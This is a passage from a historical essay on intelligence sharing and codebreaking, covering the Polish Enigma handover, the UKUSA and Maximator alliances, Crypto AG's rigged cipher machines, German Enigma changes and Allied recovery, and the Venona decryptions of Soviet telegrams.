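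A full set needed 26 sheets for each rotor order, or 1,560 for all sixty. The Poles could not make that many, and the British promised to make them. Welchman (1986), in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe*, concludes that on 17 January 1940 Alan Turing took a set to the Poles, who were by then working near Paris, and that both teams immediately began to break keys. In May the Germans stopped enciphering the starting position twice, which made the sheets useless.

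The Polish methods therefore helped the British for only a few months, but the wiring remained useful throughout the war. Welchman also argues that the early successes won the codebreakers the staff and money they needed to survive the change in May. They relied on German operators' mistakes until enough bombes arrived.

Estimates of how much time the British saved vary. The Foreign Office Historians say at least a year. Welchman thought that Dilly Knox, who led the British work on Enigma, was only one guess away from success. In *Poland's Decisive Role in Cracking Enigma and Transforming the UK's SIGINT Operations*, an article for the British defence institute RUSI, former GCHQ historian Tony Comer sees no reason to think the British would ever have found the answer, because colleagues laughed at the one person who suggested it and never tested the idea. His "ever" is too strong, because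 in May 1941 the British took an undamaged Enigma from the submarine *U-110*, as Deutsch recounts, and could have traced its wiring. If they would have captured it anyway, the handover saved them at most 22 months on the wiring, though they badly needed those months to build up an organisation.

Poland itself gained very little. Its codebreakers could not recover the lost traffic before Germany invaded on 1 September, and the intelligence their work later produced went mainly to other countries' armies.

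### Allies who fell into enemy hands

The Poles wanted to set up a single codebreaking centre with the French and British, but the French refused, according to Deutsch. The British then asked for the Polish team, but its chief insisted on staying with the Polish forces in France. When France surrendered in June 1940, some of the people who knew the secret were on territory that Germany could occupy at any time.

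*The Poles and Enigma after 1940* (Turing, 2018), by Alan Turing's nephew Dermot, uses archival records to trace what happened to the Polish codebreakers. From October 1940 they worked in a château in southern France under Gustave Bertrand, the French intelligence officer who had obtained the German documents for Rejewski. The Vichy government, which collaborated with Germany and also spied on the Allies, paid their wages. Before the invasion, Bertrand had ordered copies of the Polish Enigma replica from a Paris factory, and parts kept reaching him after the Germans occupied the city. By September 1942 he had assembled three machines. A German inspector who found the parts might well have asked why a French firm was making them.

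The British worried about Bertrand's loyalties and told him little or nothing about what their bombes were achieving. This limited what he could betray, but he still knew that the Allies had broken Enigma, and the Germans could have replaced it if they had learned even that. The danger became acute in November 1942, when German troops occupied southern France. The team had just left, but in March 1943 the Germans captured its two Polish chiefs, Gwido Langer and Maksymilian Ciężki, on their way to Spain, though neither man gave the secret away.

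Rejewski and Zygalski reached Britain that August. They had considerable success against German police ciphers, but the British excluded them from current work on Enigma. Rejewski objected in writing in 1944. The British had a sensible security reason for this, since both men had spent years in occupied or hostile territory, but they also turned away two of the most experienced Enigma codebreakers alive.

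### The Anglo-American agreements

In February 1941, ten months before the United States entered the war, four American codebreakers visited Bletchley Park and gave the British a working reconstruction of Japan's diplomatic cipher machine. In return, the British showed them the work on Enigma, including the bombe, on condition that they tell only their chiefs, and only by word of mouth. The Americans took home far less on Enigma than they had given on the Japanese machine, which caused some resentment in Washington.

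The American navy pressed Britain to share more in 1942. The new four-rotor Enigma had kept the British from reading Atlantic U-boat messages for most of the year, while U-boats were sinking ships off the American coast. In October the two navies agreed to collaborate fully on German naval ciphers, exchanging intercepts, keys and cribs. The Americans would build their own bombes and take the lead on Japanese naval ciphers.

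The American army signed its own agreement with Bletchley Park on 17 May 1943. The War Department (1943) approved the text a month later. The agreement covered the ciphers of the Axis armies, air forces and secret services, and required the two sides to exchange everything they knew about intercepting and solving them. The Americans took main responsibility for Japan, and the British for Germany and Italy.

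The negotiators feared that "a leakage at any one point would jeopardize intelligence from these sources" in every theatre of war. So they limited the best intelligence to "those who require to receive the intelligence for the proper discharge of their duties". American readers had to follow the British security rules, which warned that Ultra "would probably forever be lost to our cause" if the enemy came to suspect it. The War Department's 1944 rules for the Pacific repeated some of the British wording almost exactly.

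The agreement also required both sides to send decrypts in their most secure systems, so that weak allied ciphers wouldn't expose the secret. According to Comer's RUSI article, by June 1940 the Germans could read every British military cipher system except the Typex machine. Each side also had to warn the other at once if it learned that an enemy had broken one of the other's ciphers. They would then consider carefully how to respond, because a sudden change of cipher might reveal where the warning came from. A case like this had arisen in 1942, when decrypts helped the British discover that the Axis was reading the reports of the American military attaché in Cairo.

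The British kept more control over Enigma than the promise of a complete exchange suggests. The Americans could select any decrypts they wanted, but their staff would learn to solve Enigma in Britain, on British machines and in coordination with Bletchley Park. When sending intelligence to commanders in the field raised security questions, the head of Bletchley Park had the final say. Both sides agreed that a duplicate operation in America would be impractical and would add risk. But the American general who recommended the agreement told his superiors that it would give the Americans the experience they needed to become independent of Britain.

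In March 1946, the agreement now called UKUSA extended the partnership into peacetime and widened its targets from Axis communications to foreign communications in general. Each side would share its intercepts, methods and results unless both agreed to an exception. Neither could reveal that the agreement existed, or deal with a third country on codebreaking without consulting the other. The agreement's definition of "foreign" communications excluded those of the United States and the British Empire, but not those of other friendly countries, such as France.

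### Disguised reports for Moscow

Britain shared some of the same intelligence with the Soviet Union but hid where it came from. In April 1941 Churchill warned Stalin that German tank divisions were moving towards Poland. The warning was based on Enigma decrypts, but Churchill attributed it to a trusted agent. Stalin ignored it. After Germany invaded in June, the British military mission in Moscow passed on more reports with invented or vague sources. In April 1943 Britain warned the Soviets of the German plan to attack at Kursk, which it had learned from a decrypted Lorenz message.

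The British had good reason to disguise the source, because decrypts showed that the Germans were reading some Soviet ciphers. A Soviet officer who repeated the true source in a signal could have ended Ultra. But the disguise also made the intelligence less credible, just as British commanders had learned to ignore reports credited to imaginary agents. Stalin already suspected that Britain wanted to drag him into the war, so he could easily dismiss a report from an unnamed agent.

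It also failed to hide Ultra from Moscow. John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley Park, was passing on the decrypts themselves.

The Soviet Union was a target as well as an ally. The Americans started Venona in the middle of the war. The Polish unit that Rejewski joined that summer, at Felden near London, was secretly monitoring Soviet signals with British approval, as Dermot Turing recounts.

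### Who else could read Crypto AG machines

The CIA and the BND both told allies about the machines. The Americans had been informing GCHQ since at least 1973, apparently without consulting the Germans. According to Jacobs, BND officers later described the British as permanent free riders on the operation. The Germans shared what they knew through Maximator, a European signals intelligence alliance.

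Denmark proposed the alliance in 1976, initially with Sweden and Germany, and the Netherlands joined in 1978. The members wanted to divide the cost of intercepting satellite traffic, and they also exchanged details of the rigged ciphers. Jacobs reports that they rejected other countries that asked to join. France joined in 1985 with strong German support, even though the NSA had insisted on keeping the French out of the purchase of Crypto AG fifteen years earlier.

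The members shared raw intercepts and descriptions of the ciphers, but not usually how they solved them. Each did its own deciphering, so that no partner could feed it invented messages. For at least the first few decades, they discussed signals as a group but codebreaking only in pairs. A diagram from 1990 that Jacobs published shows that Sweden received everything through Denmark. According to a BND document, the countries let in on the secret, which also included Britain and Israel, learned how the machines worked but not who owned the company. This limit was sensible because the agencies might have lost only one family of machines if a partner had revealed a weak cipher.

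Jacobs says that once the partners had the design, they often used correlation attacks, which test one shift register at a time. An invented example is a machine with three registers of 20 cells each that outputs whichever digit at least two of them produce. Together the registers have 2⁶⁰ starting states, about a billion billion. But the output matches each register three times in four, since it differs only when the other two both disagree with that register.

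Suppose a codebreaker has a crib that reveals 400 digits of the key. The right starting state for one register will match about 300 of them. Wrong ones will match about 200, and even the best of the million wrong ones will seldom reach 260. Testing the three registers separately takes about three million trials. Newman's section used the same idea against the wheels of Lorenz.

A customer or a hostile service could take a machine apart, work out the circuit and look for the same flaw without owning the factory. The Egyptians, for example, had found a weakness in the H-460. Until the late 1980s, the intelligence agencies knew about correlation attacks and academics did not. Then researchers published the technique, and any competent mathematician could try it.

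The Dutch found a way to make a weakness harder for others to use. Their codebreakers helped Philips weaken the commercial version of its Aroflex machine, but breaking it still meant finding the right one among 2²⁴, or about 17 million, systems of equations. Each system had 150 equations in about 110 unknown digits, so a wrong one would almost certainly contradict itself. General-purpose computers of the time were too slow to test them all, so Philips designed a special chip that could test a system in 150 steps, at a million steps a second, and get through all of them in about 42 minutes. The Dutch sold the device to their Maximator partners and to the Americans. But this protection weakens as computers improve, and a modern laptop could probably test every system in minutes.

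### Partners who were also targets

The CIA wanted to sell rigged Crypto AG machines to Turkey, a NATO member, but the BND objected. When the Americans couldn't persuade the Germans, they went to the Dutch, who arranged for Turkey to get the special Aroflex cipher machine. The Dutch office responsible for protecting communications made the arrangement and kept it from the country's own codebreakers for several years. When an unknown cipher began to appear in Turkish traffic, the other Maximator members asked the Dutch codebreakers about it, but they didn't know what it was.

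Belgium's partners in military signals intelligence could also read its diplomatic messages. Koop's *A unique note from the BND about European SIGINT alliances* (2020) analyses a handwritten German note from about 1986 that lists Belgium in the Club of Five, where it exchanged military intercepts with Germany, France, Denmark and the Netherlands. Belgium was not in Maximator, a separate alliance, and it bought weakened Crypto AG machines whose messages members of Maximator and the Anglo-American alliance could read. Warning Belgium would have meant giving up those messages and trusting another government with the secret.

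### Did sharing shorten the secrets' lives?

All these arrangements stayed out of public view for a long time:

| Arrangement | In place by | First public account | Years hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish handover | 1939 | 1967 | 28 |
| UKUSA | 1946 | 1972 | 26 |
| Britain's knowledge of the rigged machines | 1973 | 2020 | 47 |
| Maximator | 1976 | 2020 | 44 |
| Club of Five | Early 1980s | 2010 | About 30 |

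Former allies published the Enigma story before the British did. Władysław Kozaczuk, a Polish historian, revealed the Polish success in 1967, and Bertrand published his book in 1973 because an inaccurate account had infuriated him. Few people in Britain or America noticed either book, which Deutsch blames on their indifference to anything in a foreign language. Germany had lost the war long before, so Britain lost some control over the story but no intelligence about German forces.

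The decisive leak about Crypto AG came from the owners' side, through the CIA and BND histories. Jacobs revealed Maximator two months after journalists exposed the company. The German note about the alliances came from the same collection of documents. At least six other governments had known about the weak ciphers, some for decades, and none had publicly exposed the operation.

However, the date a secret became public is a poor guide to when its targets learned of it. Argentina changed its keys in 1982, perhaps because of a remark by a British politician. Venona is the clearest example. Philby learned about it as Britain's liaison officer in Washington, so Moscow knew decades before the public did.

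Sharing the secret almost certainly lengthened the lead over Enigma. The Poles were losing their ability to read Enigma when they invited the British and French to Pyry, and the British, later with the Americans, read it for most of the next six years.

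## Keeping access when the target changes its equipment

A codebreaker can keep its success secret and still lose its lead, because targets also improve their security for unrelated reasons. The Poles shared their work on Enigma in 1939 because a German improvement had cut them off from most of the traffic. Nobody in Berlin knew that Poland was reading Enigma. German signals officers were tightening their procedures as their forces grew, and would have done so anyway. Some targets do change their ciphers because they learn that they are being read, as the Soviet Union did in 1927 after British ministers quoted its telegrams, and perhaps in 1948.

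### Small changes to Enigma, 1936–1938

Rejewski recalled that the Germans made no significant changes to the Enigma cipher from 1933 to 1935. During that time they changed the rotor order only once every three months. They began changing it monthly in February 1936 and daily in November. In October 1936 they also began using five to eight plugboard cables instead of six. This hampered the Poles' main hand method, which relied on the plugboard leaving most letters unchanged.

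The Poles responded by making a catalogue. Because operators enciphered their starting letters twice, a day's messages showed which letter in fourth place went with each letter in first place. If A went with K, K with D and D with A, those letters formed a cycle of three. Moving the plugboard cables changed the letters in a cycle but not its length, so the lengths helped identify the rotor setting. The Poles built a device called the cyclometer to find the lengths for all 6 × 17,576 = 105,456 settings, and recorded them on cards. The catalogue took over a year to make, but with it they could find a day's key in 10 to 15 minutes.

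On 2 November 1937, when the Poles' card catalogue was ready, the Germans replaced the reflector, which made all the cards useless. The Poles worked out the new wiring and started the catalogue again. Over two weeks early in 1938, they read 75 per cent of the Enigma messages they intercepted, and Rejewski thought that slightly more staff would have raised this to 90 per cent. In September 1938 the Germans stopped giving all operators the same starting position for the day, so the catalogue no longer worked. Within weeks, the Poles designed the bomba and Zygalski's perforated sheets.

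### Two extra rotors, December 1938

The Germans added two rotors on 15 December 1938. The Poles soon worked out the new wiring because the SD, the Nazi party's security service, received the rotors too but kept the old procedure for starting positions. The Poles had been reading SD messages since its network appeared in September 1937, and Rejewski could still use his old equations on them.

But the Poles had only six bombas, and there were now sixty rotor orders. On average, one day in ten the Germans used only the old rotors, and the six machines could still cover every order. Then in January 1939 the Germans raised the number of cables to between seven and ten. The bomba worked only if the repeated letter had no cable, and ten cables left only six letters without one. Regular reading resumed in January 1940, thirteen months after the new rotors appeared, with the sheets the British had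 made.

Germany took away most of the Poles' access by adding only two rotors to each machine's set, even though the Poles still understood the machine completely. Anyone who measures a lead only by what they know how to solve will miss this danger.

### The U-boats' fourth rotor

On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats began using a four-rotor Enigma with a key of their own. Sale's *The Breaking of German Naval Enigma* explains that the fourth rotor could start in any of 26 positions but did not turn during a message. The navy had two of these rotors and two thin reflectors, and used each combination for a month. At the start of a month the codebreakers therefore faced 2 × 2 × 26 = 104 possibilities for every setting of the other three rotors.

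Bletchley Park had worked out the wiring of the new rotor by December 1941, after an operator made a mistake while the machines were being tested. But it had no four-rotor bombes. At the speeds given earlier, a standard bombe needed 112 runs to test all 336 naval rotor orders, which took about two days. Testing all 26 positions of a fourth rotor as well raised that to about 53 days. Bletchley had only 16 bombes at the end of 1941, and the army and air force sections also wanted them.

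It also lost its best cribs, because the Germans had just issued a new edition of the codebook U-boats used to shorten their weather reports before enciphering them. Sale blames the blackout mainly on the shortage of bombes. The loss of cribs was at least as serious, since even a four-rotor bombe would have needed a crib to test.

On 30 October 1942 sailors from the British destroyer *Petard* boarded the sinking *U-559* and took the new weather codebook. Two of them drowned when they went back for more. The recovery then worked like this:

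1. German shore stations broadcast weather information that included the U-boats' reports, in a cipher Bletchley could already read.
2. The codebook let the codebreakers turn a report back into the exact letters the U-boat had enciphered, which gave them a crib.
3. The weather stations had only three-rotor machines. To communicate with them, the U-boats set the fourth rotor to a neutral position at which their machine behaved like the old one, so a three-rotor bombe could find the setting.
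4. The U-boats' other messages that day used the same rotor order and plugboard. The codebreakers had only to try the fourth rotor's 26 positions.

*Triton Strikes Back*, an online account, reports that on 13 December Bletchley could again tell the Admiralty where the U-boats were. It had been almost unable to do so for the previous ten and a half months.

In March 1943 the Germans replaced the weather codebook again. This time the blackout lasted about nine days, because *U-559* had also yielded a codebook for short signals about convoys, which supplied other cribs.

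### What the blackout cost

By British count, submarines sank 432 Allied and neutral ships (roughly 2.2 million tons) in 1941 and about 1,160 (roughly 6.3 million tons) in 1942. The fourth rotor may help explain the increase. Deutsch reports that during about two months in mid-1941, when Bletchley was reading the navy's messages with captured keys, the Germans attacked only one of some fifty North Atlantic convoys. The Admiralty steered the rest around the U-boats, but it was much less able to do so in 1942.

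But sinkings rose from 26 ships in December 1941 to 62 in January 1942, before the fourth rotor came into use. The United States had entered the war, and U-boats were attacking ships that sailed alone along its coast. Knowing a U-boat's position is much less useful when there is no convoy to divert. From early 1942 the Germans were also reading the cipher the Allies used for convoys, and by the end of that year they had many more U-boats. In March 1943, when Bletchley was reading U-boat messages for most of the month, submarines still sank 108 ships.

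The historian Jürgen Rohwer, whom Deutsch cites, also warned against treating Ultra as the whole of Allied radio intelligence. Direction-finding continued throughout the blackout. The Allies probably lost many ships because of the fourth rotor in the second half of 1942, when the U-boats had returned to the convoy routes, and relatively few before that. Nobody can give a reliable figure, because it depends on which convoys the Admiralty would have diverted and whether the U-boats would then have found others.

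### Losing a key without a new machine

Smaller changes cut off access all the time. *The History of Hut 6*, an internal history by the Bletchley section that attacked army and air force Enigma, describes Orange, a key the SS used for general administration, including that of concentration camps. Each morning the camps radioed their prisoner numbers to Berlin in a simple code that replaced digits with letters. Clerks took those letters from the day's Enigma plugboard, so solving the code revealed five of its cables. With this help, Hut 6 broke Orange on an average of 19 days a month from May 1942 to January 1943.

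Then the SS moved the reports to landlines. Over the next seven months, Hut 6 broke Orange on about seven days a month. More bombe time might have preserved access, but Orange was not important enough to justify the extra time.

The German police made a similar change in September 1944, when they adopted a better hand cipher but kept the same Enigma machine. Hut 6 had usually solved their Enigma key by finding messages that the police had also sent in a weaker hand cipher. After the change, the number of days whose keys Hut 6 solved fell from twelve in August to two in September, one in October and none in November, before recovering to seven in December.

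In these cases and the larger ones, recovery depended heavily on users who had not switched when everyone else did. The SD kept its old procedure in 1938, and the weather stations kept their three-rotor machines in 1942. In late 1944 the air force was introducing a reflector that users could rewire, which made one of its keys unbreakable in the west. Hut 6 still broke a related key for another two weeks because Balkan stations had the old reflector. A big organisation can rarely replace all its equipment on the same day, and the old and new equipment have to communicate in the meantime.

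### Why Germany kept Enigma

The German navy had good reason to investigate Enigma's security, and did so several times. Three months after the navy lost its Atlantic supply ships in June 1941, a British submarine surprised U-boats meeting at a remote bay in the Cape Verde Islands. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, wrote in his war diary that the submarine could hardly have been there by chance. Erhard Maertens, the head of naval communications, investigated and cleared Enigma.

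Early in 1943, the Germans had their best evidence that the Allies were reading Enigma. They were reading a convoy cipher that carried British estimates of U-boat positions, so they could compare these with the true positions. They concluded that sightings, direction-finding and radar could account for all but two or three of the estimates. That August, German intelligence received a report through Switzerland that the Allies were reading orders to the U-boats. The source was said to work in the US Navy Department, but the German navy still kept Enigma.

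The investigators had reasons for these conclusions, which now look foolish. The Allies did have radar, direction-finding and reconnaissance aircraft. German codebreakers found no mention of Enigma decrypts in the Allied messages they could read, because the Allies sent the decrypts in ciphers the Germans could not read. The British estimates were often wrong. The investigators took captured keys seriously, but keys expire, so they could treat the danger as temporary.

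The Germans made two mistakes that better information about the Allies wouldn't have fixed. One was relying on the enormous number of keys instead of having their own codebreakers attack the machine with all the resources an enemy might have. In 1944 a naval cryptanalyst, Hans-Joachim Frowein, did show that the four-rotor Enigma could be solved with a crib of about 25 letters. The navy responded by restricting which rotors could go in the right-hand position.

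The other was to judge each incident largely by itself. Suppose, using invented figures, that the investigators start by thinking there is one chance in 1,000 that the enemy is reading Enigma, and that each suspicious loss is three times as likely if he is. After one loss the chance is still only 0.3 per cent, so radar or bad luck is a much more likely explanation. After six it is 42 per cent, and after ten it is 98 per cent. An inquiry that explains away each loss separately will never reach that conclusion. The calculation exaggerates the effect because it treats the losses as independent, when a new Allied radar could also have caused several of them.

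The people who ran the German ciphers also judged whether they were secure. Replacing Enigma would have meant making and distributing tens of thousands of machines during a war, and adding rotors and new reflectors was much cheaper. These changes caused the Allies serious trouble, though the Germans never found out how much.

### Crypto AG's customers find the flaws

Crypto AG's owners controlled the next model, but they had to worry about customers who studied the machines they already had.

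Italy and Egypt had both found the weakness in the H-460 by 1976, and they demanded an explanation. Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, calmed them down. The company took the machines back and fitted the modified but still readable cipher, in a different form for each customer. Egypt's complaints in 1978 concerned the T-450, a related machine for teleprinters. Jürg Spörndli, a Crypto AG engineer who didn't know who owned the company, had designed a repair that the NSA couldn't break. The NSA designed another that kept the machine readable, and Crypto Museum reports that Egypt got the NSA's version after an internal fight.

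The owners were less lucky with Yugoslavia. In late November 1978, officials in Belgrade showed two visitors from Crypto AG how to break the MCC-314, which enciphered many channels at once. Two NSA employees flew to Frankfurt with a suitable repair, but learned that the company's engineers had already given the customer their own.

The worst discovery came in February 1979, when Spörndli found that about 100 characters of known text were enough to break the HC-500 series. He had probably attended a seminar by Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography. The HC-500 was the company's flagship. It had been on the market for two years, and the company had sold more than 1,700. Its NSA designer had expected the cipher to last at least 20 years.

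A short stretch of known text can be so damaging because subtracting it from the cipher text reveals the key digits used there. Take the four-cell shift register described earlier, which produced 00010011 and so on. The first four digits, 0001, are its starting state. An attacker who doesn't know which cells it adds together can work this out from the next four:

- From 0001 the next digit is 0, so the register does not use the fourth cell.
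- From 0010 it is 0, so the register does not use the third.
- From 0100 it is 1, so it uses the second.
- From 1001 it is 1, so it must also use the first.

Eight known digits were enough to work out the whole circuit and every digit it will produce. The HC-500's cipher was far more complicated, but 100 characters is only a line or two of text, and diplomats and officers often begin messages in standard ways.

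The NSA prepared a repair, which for the portable model meant soldering in three new memory chips. In June the Argentine navy also found the weakness and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires, where he offered the repair at once. The Argentines accepted it and asked the company not to tell their neighbours about the flaw, because they wanted to read those neighbours' messages. The CIA suspected that a former employee had tipped off the Argentines but never proved it. Spörndli's discovery had put the owners only four months ahead of them.

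### Frutiger and ATHENA

The former employee was Peter Frutiger, who had run Crypto AG's research department and liked to repair weak ciphers properly. He replaced the weak cipher in the Syrian army's CSE-280 voice encryptors with a secure one. By the time the NSA found out in late 1976, it could no longer read the Syrian traffic. Wagner dismissed Frutiger in March 1977, although the NSA and CIA thought he would be more dangerous outside the company. The NSA tried, without his knowledge, to find him another job.

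Frutiger later said he had left for reasons of conscience. The minutes of a 1975 meeting at Motorola list him alongside NSA and CIA representatives, which gives some support to his claim that he knew about the agencies. If he did know, the owners lost their access to Syria's communications because of one of the few employees they had trusted with the secret.

His successor, who also knew the secret, could not handle angry customers and suspicious colleagues, began drinking heavily and lost the job. The owners then recruited Widman, whom the CIA code-named ATHENA. They made him a scientific adviser reporting directly to the chief executive, so he could change ciphers without running a department. In 1981 he replaced the HC-500's cipher with one that resisted even an advanced attack using known text, but that the agencies could still read as easily as before.

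ATHENA was as useful for keeping customers as for his work on ciphers. He openly discussed the old weaknesses and truthfully said they dated from before his time. When Chile threatened to buy from the American firm Datotek, he argued that Datotek would never get an export licence, knowing that the NSA could block one. After the Falklands War, Argentina demanded to know how the British had read its messages. ATHENA blamed its analogue voice scramblers, which were insecure, and insisted that nobody had broken the HC-500. Argentina kept buying from Crypto AG.

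These repairs became harder over time. Each one had to satisfy a customer who had found the previous weakness, while leaving another that the NSA could exploit. The NSA could stay ahead by using more computing power, but customers learned from each discovery what to look for.

### How long recovery took, and the warning signs

| Change | When the holder noticed | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| New Enigma reflector, November 1937 | At once | A few months |
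| Two extra rotors, December 1938 | At once | 13 months |
| U-boats' fourth rotor, February 1942 | Before it came into use | 10½ months |
| SS camp reports moved to landlines, early 1943 | From a German announcement | Never fully |
| New weather codebook, March 1943 | At once | About 9 days |
| New police hand cipher, September 1944 | Within the month | About 3 months |
| Frutiger's repair for Syria, by 1976 | Late 1976 | No recovery recorded |
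| Flaw found in the HC-500, February 1979 | Four months before a customer complained | No gap recorded |

Noticing was usually the easy part, because messages stopped making sense. What shortened a blackout was having another source of cribs or enough spare machines. In several cases the holder could also have seen the loss coming. The signs to watch for are:

- Decrypts mention new equipment, or operators start testing it. Bletchley learned about the fourth rotor this way.
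- The target separates its most important users from everyone else. The U-boats had their own key four months before they had the fourth rotor.
- Access depends on one habit or one routine report, as it did with Orange.
- Traffic drops although the target is as busy as ever, which may mean that it has moved to cables.
- The target's questions become more technical. Vague complaints are less worrying, and when the Egyptians later criticised features that had nothing to do with security, ATHENA concluded that they were guessing.
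- Someone without inside knowledge finds the flaw. If Spörndli could do it, so could the Argentine navy.
- Researchers begin publishing on the methods that the lead relies on.

### The spread of public cryptography

Crypto AG's owners had the least control over published research. When the NSA designed the H-460 in the 1960s, few people outside government could have judged its cipher. By the late 1980s academics were openly debating such designs, partly because of the excitement over public-key cryptography, and foreign governments were hiring people who understood them. The NSA could see that it would get steadily harder to design a cipher that passed academic scrutiny and still let the agency read the messages.

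Some governments stopped buying cipher equipment abroad. Saddam Hussein insisted that Iraq make its own, and the company lost most of its market there. Home-made ciphers may be weak, but the NSA would have had to attack them without inside help, as the Allies had attacked Enigma. After the Soviet bloc collapsed, the company gained customers who no longer wanted Soviet machines, but not enough to restore its profits.

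By around 2000, strong published ciphers were in general use and ran as software on ordinary computers, so a government no longer needed a Swiss machine to get good encryption. Messages were also moving from radio to optical fibre, where the NSA had more trouble intercepting them. The CIA still owned Crypto AG and could sell machines whose encryption it could break, but fewer governments had a reason to buy them.

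## Spies inside the codebreaking agencies, and the Venona messages

Crypto AG's owners lost their advantage slowly, as researchers published better methods and customers found better machines. A spy among the codebreakers can end a lead much faster, because he can tell the target which ciphers to replace first. The Soviet Union had at least three such agents in the 1940s. John Cairncross took German decrypts out of Bletchley Park, William Weisband reported on American work against Soviet ciphers, and Kim Philby received the results of Venona. Weisband probably helped end most American reading of current Soviet messages, but work on Venona's old messages continued for about thirty years after Moscow learned of the project.

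### How a repeated page exposes two telegrams

Moscow had adopted one-time pads after British ministers quoted its telegrams in 1927, but the duplicate pages undid their protection. Take the clerk in the earlier example, who turned the codebook number 4829 into 1134 by adding the pad digits 7315. Suppose that a clerk in another office has a copy of the same page and adds 7315 to the codebook number 2056, which gives 9361. Subtracting one cipher number from the other, without borrowing, removes the pad digits:

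1134 − 9361 = 2873, and 4829 − 2056 = 2873.

An eavesdropper who has only the two telegrams therefore knows the difference between two codebook numbers, although he doesn't yet know either number.

If he knows that 4829 is very common, perhaps because it stands for a full stop, he can then guess that the first telegram contains it at this point. The second must then contain 4829 − 2873 = 2056. If 2056 is also common, the guess is probably right. In a codebook of 10,000 numbers, 100 of them common, a wrong guess would produce a common number about one time in 100. Three wrong guesses in a row would all do so only about one time in a million.

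The codebreaker first has to find telegrams enciphered with the same pad page, which different offices may have sent months or years apart. Two telegrams that open with the same stock phrase and use the same page begin with the same cipher digits. Among 10,000 telegrams there are about 50 million pairs, and the first eight digits agree by chance in only one pair in 100 million, so even a few matches are good evidence that someone has reused pages.

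Richard Hallock, an Army lieutenant and former archaeologist, found the first such evidence in the autumn of 1943 while studying telegrams about trade, mostly American war supplies for the Soviet Union. In November 1944 his colleague Cecil Phillips and others discovered that hundreds of the pages in a second, unidentified system, which turned out to be the KGB's, had duplicates in the trade traffic.

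A leak to Moscow may have helped the American codebreakers. In the spring of 1944 Lauchlin Currie, an aide to President Roosevelt, apparently told Soviet contacts that the Americans were about to break a Soviet code. On 1 May KGB clerks changed how they told the receiver which pad page to use. Benson and Warner think the change was cosmetic and meant to please superiors. The new method left the page numbers unenciphered, which made duplicate pages easier to find.

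Removing the pad digits left only codebook numbers, and the Americans had no usable copy of the codebook. Meredith Gardner, a linguist, reconstructed it from how the numbers occurred together. Late in 1946 he solved the table that clerks used to spell out English words, and on 20 December he read a 1944 telegram listing scientists working on the atomic bomb.

A pad page held 300 digits, enough for 75 codebook numbers. If a telegram continued onto a page with no duplicate, codebreakers could never read that part.

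### What the telegrams revealed

The NSA's published account of Venona gives the share of KGB telegrams that the analysts could read, at least in part:

| Telegrams to Moscow | Share readable |
|---|---|
| New York, 1942 | 1.8% |
| New York, 1943 | 15% |
| New York, 1944 | 49% |
| Washington, 1945 | 1.5% |

The share of telegrams that analysts read depended mainly on how many duplicate pages each office happened to use. In 1942 the New York office sent nearly 1,300 telegrams, and they read parts of just 23.

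The order of the codebook also mattered. The one that the KGB introduced late in 1943 listed words alphabetically with rising numbers. To use an invented English example, if an analyst knew that 4100 meant "factory" and 4150 meant "family", then 4120 had to be a word between them. The older codebook scrambled the order, and the Americans did not break into it until December 1953. They did not realise until then that they had held most of the solution since 1945, when an American team took a photocopy of the codebook from a German castle. Finnish troops had found the scorched original at Petsamo.

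The telegrams referred to agents by covernames, which the FBI had to match with real people. In June 1950 Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who worked with Gardner, listed 64 covernames he had identified, some only tentatively, and 206 he had not. Thirty-four of the 64 belonged to Americans who were apparently working for the KGB. Venona led investigators to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the atomic bomb, and to Julius Rosenberg, who ran a group of technical spies.

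The search for the British diplomat Donald Maclean shows how slow the work was. By early 1949 the analysts knew that some wartime KGB telegrams from Washington quoted British Foreign Office messages under the heading "Material G". Gardner thought the G might stand for a category of document, the ambassador, Lord Halifax (Russian often uses G for H), or the spy. In August 1950 another analyst, Carolyn Gray, recovered a passage in which G had deciphered a telegram from Churchill to Roosevelt, which meant G was a person. The following spring analysts solved the opening of another telegram and connected G with an agent called Homer. By early May 1951 Maclean was the only suspect left.

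People named in the telegrams were not necessarily spies. An internal NSA history by Benson (1995) opens with a warning that some were public figures whom nobody had ever suspected, and that others might have been helping the FBI. Some identifications remain disputed, above all that of the State Department official Alger Hiss as the agent Ales, which Benson considered beyond doubt.

### Keeping the decrypts out of court

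The first person the FBI arrested because of Venona was Judith Coplon, a young analyst at the Justice Department. Agents sent documents through her office as bait, and in March 1949 they caught her with a KGB officer and found papers in her purse. FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, or possibly someone above him, forbade agents to mention the Venona telegrams at her trial. Lamphere testified that the FBI had suspected her because of a "confidential informant" that was not a wiretap. She was convicted twice, but appeal courts overturned both verdicts.

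In later cases too, investigators used a decrypt to choose a suspect and then looked for evidence they could show a jury, much as wartime commanders sent reconnaissance aircraft to convoys they had already located through decrypts. This worked when people confessed. Fuchs's information led to his courier, Harry Gold, and Gold's helped lead to David Greenglass, who implicated his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. It failed with Theodore Hall, another physicist on the bomb project. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but the government never prosecuted him, probably because it would have had to reveal the codebreaking.

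By that time Moscow already knew about Venona, so keeping the decrypts out of court hid little from the Soviet Union. But American officials could not be sure how much Moscow knew, and a trial would have revealed Venona to every other government. The decrypts would not have guaranteed convictions either, because a defence lawyer could have attacked the gaps in the translations and the FBI's inferences about who the agents were.

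Because the telegrams stayed secret, Americans argued for decades about whether people such as Rosenberg had spied, without seeing the best evidence. Even President Truman may not have seen it. Benson and Warner found no definite sign that anyone briefed him, and he kept dismissing accusations that the telegrams supported.

### Cairncross and the battle of Kursk

Cairncross worked at Bletchley Park from the summer of 1942 to the summer of 1943, helping turn decrypted German messages into usable reports. He smuggled decrypts out and gave them to a Soviet intelligence officer in London. They included information about German air force units near Kursk, where the Germans were preparing a major attack. Soviet aircraft raided German airfields in the area in May 1943, two months before the battle. Cairncross and some former Soviet officers later claimed that his decrypts had made the raids possible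 and helped the Red Army win.

Cairncross certainly passed on valuable material, but the claim about Kursk is hard to establish. Moscow also had the official British warning, reports from a spy network in Switzerland, and information from its own reconnaissance, prisoners and partisans. Kursk lay in a large bulge in the front line, an obvious place to attack, and Hitler's repeated delays gave the defenders months to prepare. Soviet commanders would probably have expected the attack without Cairncross. His most useful contribution may have been to make the British warning believable, because he supplied the original decrypts whose existence London was trying to hide.

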